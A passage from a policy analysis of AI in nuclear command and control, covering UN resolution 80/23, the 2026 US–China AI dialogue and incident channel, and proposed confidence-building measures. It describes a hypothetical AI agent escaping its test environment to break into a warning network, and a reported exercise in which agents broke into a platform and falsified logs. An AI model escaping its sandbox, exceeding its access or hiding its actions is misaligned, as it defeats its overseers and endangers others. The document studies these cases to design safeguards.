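A year later, the UN General Assembly adopted a broader text, resolution 80/23. Mexico proposed it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, describes it as the Assembly's first attempt to address AI in nuclear command. The resolution, published as the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems as a whole, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to:

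- publish policies that put human control into practice
- ensure that these systems do not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves
- tell relevant forums, voluntarily, how they are carrying this out.

The resolution covers whole systems, so it applies to early warning as well as the launch order. It does not define "control" or "oversight", and it is not legally binding.

The Assembly passed the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). No nuclear-armed state voted for it. Mennesson and Harjani, writing for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, summarise the explanations some of those states gave.

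| State | Vote | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | Against | The text leaves out AI's possible benefits for nuclear command |
| Russia | Against | Nuclear-armed states should discuss the subject among themselves first |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the other recognised nuclear powers |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text overlooks risks outside nuclear command, and differences in how states run their systems and what they disclose |
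| India | Abstained | None reported |
| Israel, North Korea | Against | None reported |

Western states described the resolution accurately in their objection, since the only benefits of AI it mentions concern disarmament. But the resolution does not ask anyone to remove AI from nuclear command, so a state could have supported it and kept using AI for early warning. Britain and France voted against it even though it quotes their own promise of human control.

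Mennesson and Harjani's explanation is probably better. They think the nuclear powers wanted to prevent even a non-binding resolution from creating expectations about their behaviour. The American vote on a companion resolution about military AI in general suggests the same motive. Klare reports that the United States had supported a similar text in 2024 but opposed this one, calling it a step towards "a global governance regime".

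The vote is therefore weak evidence of whether these governments want people to control nuclear weapons, since all the recognised nuclear powers say they do. It is better evidence that they will not let other states define what control means. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (Observer Research Foundation, 2026) similarly concludes that rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states limit what the resolution can achieve.

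The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without consensus, according to *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), so the promises of human control that governments made there did not become a joint commitment. In explaining its UN vote, Russia favoured talks among the five recognised nuclear powers as the next step, but no agreement between them on AI in nuclear command appears to be public. Resolution 80/23 put the subject on the General Assembly's agenda for autumn 2026. India repeated there that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but no result of a new vote on AI in nuclear command seems to have been reported by late November.

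### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The most active talks are between the United States and China. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two official versions, which are almost identical, except that the White House uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese government uses "AI", and promises the next exchange "by" November rather than "in" November.

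The announcement left out most of what a duty officer would need to know. It gave no opening date for the channel and did not specify which incidents would justify its use or what information the two sides would share (InfoCom, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026).

In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American preparations, said that the dialogue now existed and that the two countries were establishing the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. This suggests that the channel was not yet working. Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. By 21 November, neither government appeared to have announced that the promised exchange had taken place.

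Trump and Xi met again for an hour on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that new American restrictions on advanced chips had just added to the friction between them. The next day, Bessent said that both presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

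If both sides confirm it, this understanding would go beyond the 2024 statement by also covering conventional operations, so it might prevent some of the clashes that could lead to a nuclear crisis. It would do less to reduce the danger from a false nuclear warning. "Involved" could describe an officer who approves whatever the software reports, and someone would have to decide which operations are "major".

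It is also one official's account of a private meeting, and no joint text seems to exist. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relies on China's state news agency, reports only that Xi appealed more generally to guard against AI's risks and keep AI under human control. At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). For now, a narrow bilateral arrangement looks much more likely than a general agreement. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December.

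### Comparing the proposals

Two papers by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, published shortly before the September summit, offer more detail than the governments have. Sisson and Jiang both take part in an unofficial US–Chinese dialogue on AI and security that began in 2019. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* summarises their proposals.

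Sisson argues that only people should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would ban AI from deciding on nuclear use by itself or attacking nuclear command systems autonomously, and would protect energy, finance and healthcare as well. He also proposes a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government has publicly endorsed these ideas.

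The table compares the main options, including two that do not depend on these papers. The judgements about effect assume that both states comply.

| Measure | What a state gives up | Likely effect on a false warning |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration of human control over launch | Almost nothing | Small, because people order inadvertent launches |
| Shared definition of human control | Some freedom over its own procedures | Moderate if it covers warning as well as launch |
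| Ban on autonomous attacks on NC3 | Some automated cyber operations | Fewer intrusions that look like preparation for a strike |
| Launch notifications | Surprise in missile tests | Fewer ambiguous events |
| Incident channel | Staff time and some secrecy | An explanation before forces go on alert |
| Exchange of safety practices | Some knowledge of its own weak points | Possibly fewer errors by the rival |

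Declarations are easy enough for every nuclear-armed state to make. They are mainly useful as a basis for something more specific, such as Jiang's shared definition, meant to stop the United States and China from using the same words for very different levels of automation. The two governments could start from the requirements suggested earlier for a national rule, such as a minimum review time, and agree on them without showing each other any code. Because Russia opposes using the phrase in international agreements, the definition would probably have to start as a US–Chinese one.

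The ban on autonomous attacks is more valuable, but it makes each remaining intrusion more alarming. Suppose that over some years a rival's AI agents break into warning networks nine times by accident and once on orders. An officer who discovers one of these intrusions should think it has a 1 in 10 chance of being deliberate. If the ban prevents eight of the nine accidents, that is a large improvement, but each of the two remaining intrusions has a 1 in 2 chance of being deliberate. A ban therefore works best together with a channel through which the rival can explain the remaining accidents.

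States would also have to know which networks the ban covers. A ground station may serve both missile defence and nuclear warning, and an agent may not recognise the station's nuclear role. A detailed list would solve this but would show the rival what to target. Naming broad categories, such as missile-warning satellites and their ground stations, would reveal less. Protecting energy and finance as well, as Jiang proposes, would prevent more harm, but armed forces would find it harder to accept, so a first agreement might focus on nuclear command.

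Exchanging safety practices can serve a state's own interest, because a rival's false alarm could lead to an attack on that state. Deciding what to share is difficult. Details of how a warning system fails would help an attacker, but methods for training crews with planted errors would reveal little about the software. The exchange Bessent described is about general-purpose models before their release, so it might not cover warning centres.

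An incident channel looks like the best first step for Washington and Beijing, because both governments have already agreed to it and it restricts neither side's forces or AI development. Launch notifications would be a sensible second step. Both measures are much easier to negotiate than taking missiles off alert together. For the United States and Russia, the easiest option may be to use their existing centres, whose role has included cyber crises since 2013.

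### The first hour after an AI agent intrudes on a warning network

In a hypothetical case, an American contractor is testing an AI agent that looks for weaknesses in networks. The agent leaves its test environment, finds a working password and enters the network of a Chinese ground station. Nobody ordered this, and neither the contractor nor the Pentagon has noticed. The station happens to relay infrared satellite data to China's nuclear warning centre, and the two countries are in a crisis over Taiwan.

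The clock starts when Chinese technicians discover the intruder.

| Minutes | Without an incident channel | With a working channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Technicians disconnect the station, so the warning centre loses some satellite data. The agent keeps trying to get back in | The same |
| 10–20 | Officers trace the attempts to American addresses and suspect that someone wants to blind them before a strike | The officers have the same suspicion, but they send the American centre the time, the addresses and a request to stop |
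| 20–35 | Commanders move mobile missiles out of their bases as a precaution | The American duty officer acknowledges the message, says that nobody yet knows the cause and starts a search. Chinese commanders prepare to move the missiles but wait |
| 35–50 | American analysts, who know nothing about the agent, report launch preparations, and bombers go on alert | The contractor finds the agent. The Americans say that it is theirs, that nobody ordered the intrusion and that they will shut it down at minute 45 |
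| 50–60 | Chinese warning software mistakes sunlight on cloud for a missile. Officers already expect an attack | The software makes the same mistake. Officers have seen the intrusion attempts stop at minute 45 |

The Chinese software makes the same error in both columns. Without a channel, the officers might have put the chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000, and according to the earlier table, one alarm would raise that to 91 per cent. If the explanation had brought their estimate back down to 1 in 100,000, the same alarm would raise it to only 9 per cent, and they would have good reason to wait for radar.

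The most important message in the second column may be that nobody yet knows the cause. A duty officer who could only admit or deny responsibility might deny it, and the denial would look like a lie once technicians traced the agent. The Straits Times describes a hotline that would let officers give this answer as well as "accidental" and "unauthorised".

The search could easily take longer than half an hour. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. An agent that hid its activity this way in the example would still be running after the hour ended. The Americans could then block traffic from the reported addresses before they knew who owned the agent, which would at least give the Chinese something to check.

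A government could also use the channel to deceive, describing a deliberate intrusion as an accident to keep the other side calm while an attack began. The Chinese officers should therefore leave the station disconnected until they have checked it, and keep watching their other sensors. The explanation can give them a reason not to move missiles even though it doesn't prove that no attack is coming.

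The example depends on someone finding the right person on each side. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted by VOA, says both governments would first need to make large AI companies report serious incidents at home, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff. Sisson told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

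The planned channel should also reach the warning centres, as the Norwegian rocket incident shows. There is a real risk that it won't, because a treasury secretary has led the American side of the talks and the announcements do not mention any link to military duty officers. Responsibility for AI in Washington is also spread across several agencies. China has made AI a formal responsibility of its foreign ministry's arms control department, but that department may have no closer links to a warning centre than the US Treasury has.

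### Verification, cheap promises and unanswered calls

Lin doubts that any state could verify another's limits on AI, which is a serious objection to some of these measures. Even if an inspector could establish what a program did, an update could change it overnight, so states would have to take each other's promises of human control on trust.

The objection applies less to measures that the other side can observe. Each state can see whether the other answers a message, whether a missile test follows its notice and whether an intrusion stops when promised. Cyberattacks on nuclear command are only partly observable. A victim may find and trace an intruder in its network, but it usually cannot establish whether a person or an AI decided to attack. A ban on all intrusions into nuclear command would therefore be easier to verify than a ban on autonomous ones.

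A broader rule that also banned human-ordered intrusions would require governments to give up much more. Governments that spy on each other's command networks may value this access as a source of warning, and some may want to disable those networks in a war. Sisson's narrower rule does not ban human-ordered attacks, which makes it more acceptable but leaves the victim unsure whether a human ordered an attack. Governments could reduce this uncertainty by recording who authorised each cyber operation and showing the relevant entry after an accident. Such a record would be easy to forge, so it would help only governments that already trusted each other somewhat.

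The objection that promises are easy to make and break is strongest against declarations such as the 2024 statement, but states can also easily abandon confidence-building measures. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency.

Even a promise that is easy to break can be informative. War on the Rocks argues that a state's departure from shared expectations can provide early warning. If a rival suddenly stopped announcing missile tests, others would know to watch more closely. But a missed notice might result from a clerical error, and it could make officers more suspicious than they would have been without any agreement. Each side should therefore ask about a missed notice before drawing conclusions.

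An easy promise can also become an excuse to postpone harder work on training, independent sensors and decision time. War on the Rocks similarly warns that talks can become an end in themselves and push aside the security benefits they were meant to produce.

Unanswered calls are probably the biggest problem for a US–Chinese channel. In February 2023, Chinese officials refused to take American calls about a suspected spy balloon. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, cited by The Straits Times, says Chinese officials do not want to communicate until the top leadership has decided on a response, which may take "days if not longer". If that happened in the invented example, the message at minute 15 would go unanswered, and the second column would look much like the first.

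Leaders could reduce this problem by authorising duty officers in advance to acknowledge a message, say that an investigation is under way, and pass technical details to the people who can stop an agent. None of this would commit the government to an explanation. Regular contact should also make an urgent message less unusual, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for "a habit of talking" between the two capitals before an emergency. Even with better procedures, a leadership can still order its officers not to answer, as the balloon case shows.

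Some officials also fear that any agreement will slow their own AI development or reveal secrets. A channel does not restrict development, and Bessent has said that competition for AI leadership would not affect the understanding on human involvement. Protecting secrets is harder, because a state that reports an intrusion reveals that it detected its rival's agent, and a state that admits to one reveals something about its own agent. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Messages could therefore include only what is needed to stop the incident, such as addresses and times, and leave out how either side obtained them.

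Chris McGuire, the former White House official who wants AI throughout nuclear command, suggested after the September summit that its limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. If he is right, a modest channel that officers use would be more useful than ambitious rules still under negotiation.

### Signs that a measure is working

A communication channel is the easiest of these measures to test. Each side could send unannounced messages at night, on holidays and during military exercises, and record how long the other takes to acknowledge them. As with planted false alarms, 29 successes in a row would be good evidence of a failure rate below 1 in 10 under those conditions, where success means an answer within ten minutes. The tests should continue through political disputes, because a state that stops answering whenever relations worsen will probably not answer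 in a crisis either.

An answer is useful only if it changes what someone does, so after a real incident each government should check when the answer reached its warning centre and whether commanders delayed a move or lowered an alert because of it. For launch notifications, the centre could count how often an announced test still leads officers to call a conference about a possible attack. A falling count would be evidence that crews receive the notices and believe them.

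Declarations are harder to judge. National policies that explain how people control early warning as well as launch, as resolution 80/23 requests, would be an encouraging sign. So would a joint US–Chinese text that defines the words Bessent used after Shenzhen. If each government keeps describing the same meeting in its own terms, the two may not have a shared commitment.

A ban on attacks against nuclear command should reduce the number of detected intrusions, but that number could also fall because intruders have become better at hiding. The rival's response when one of its agents is caught would be more revealing. A state that quickly stops the agent, explains what happened and prevents a repeat is behaving as though it takes the ban seriously, even if nobody can inspect its software.
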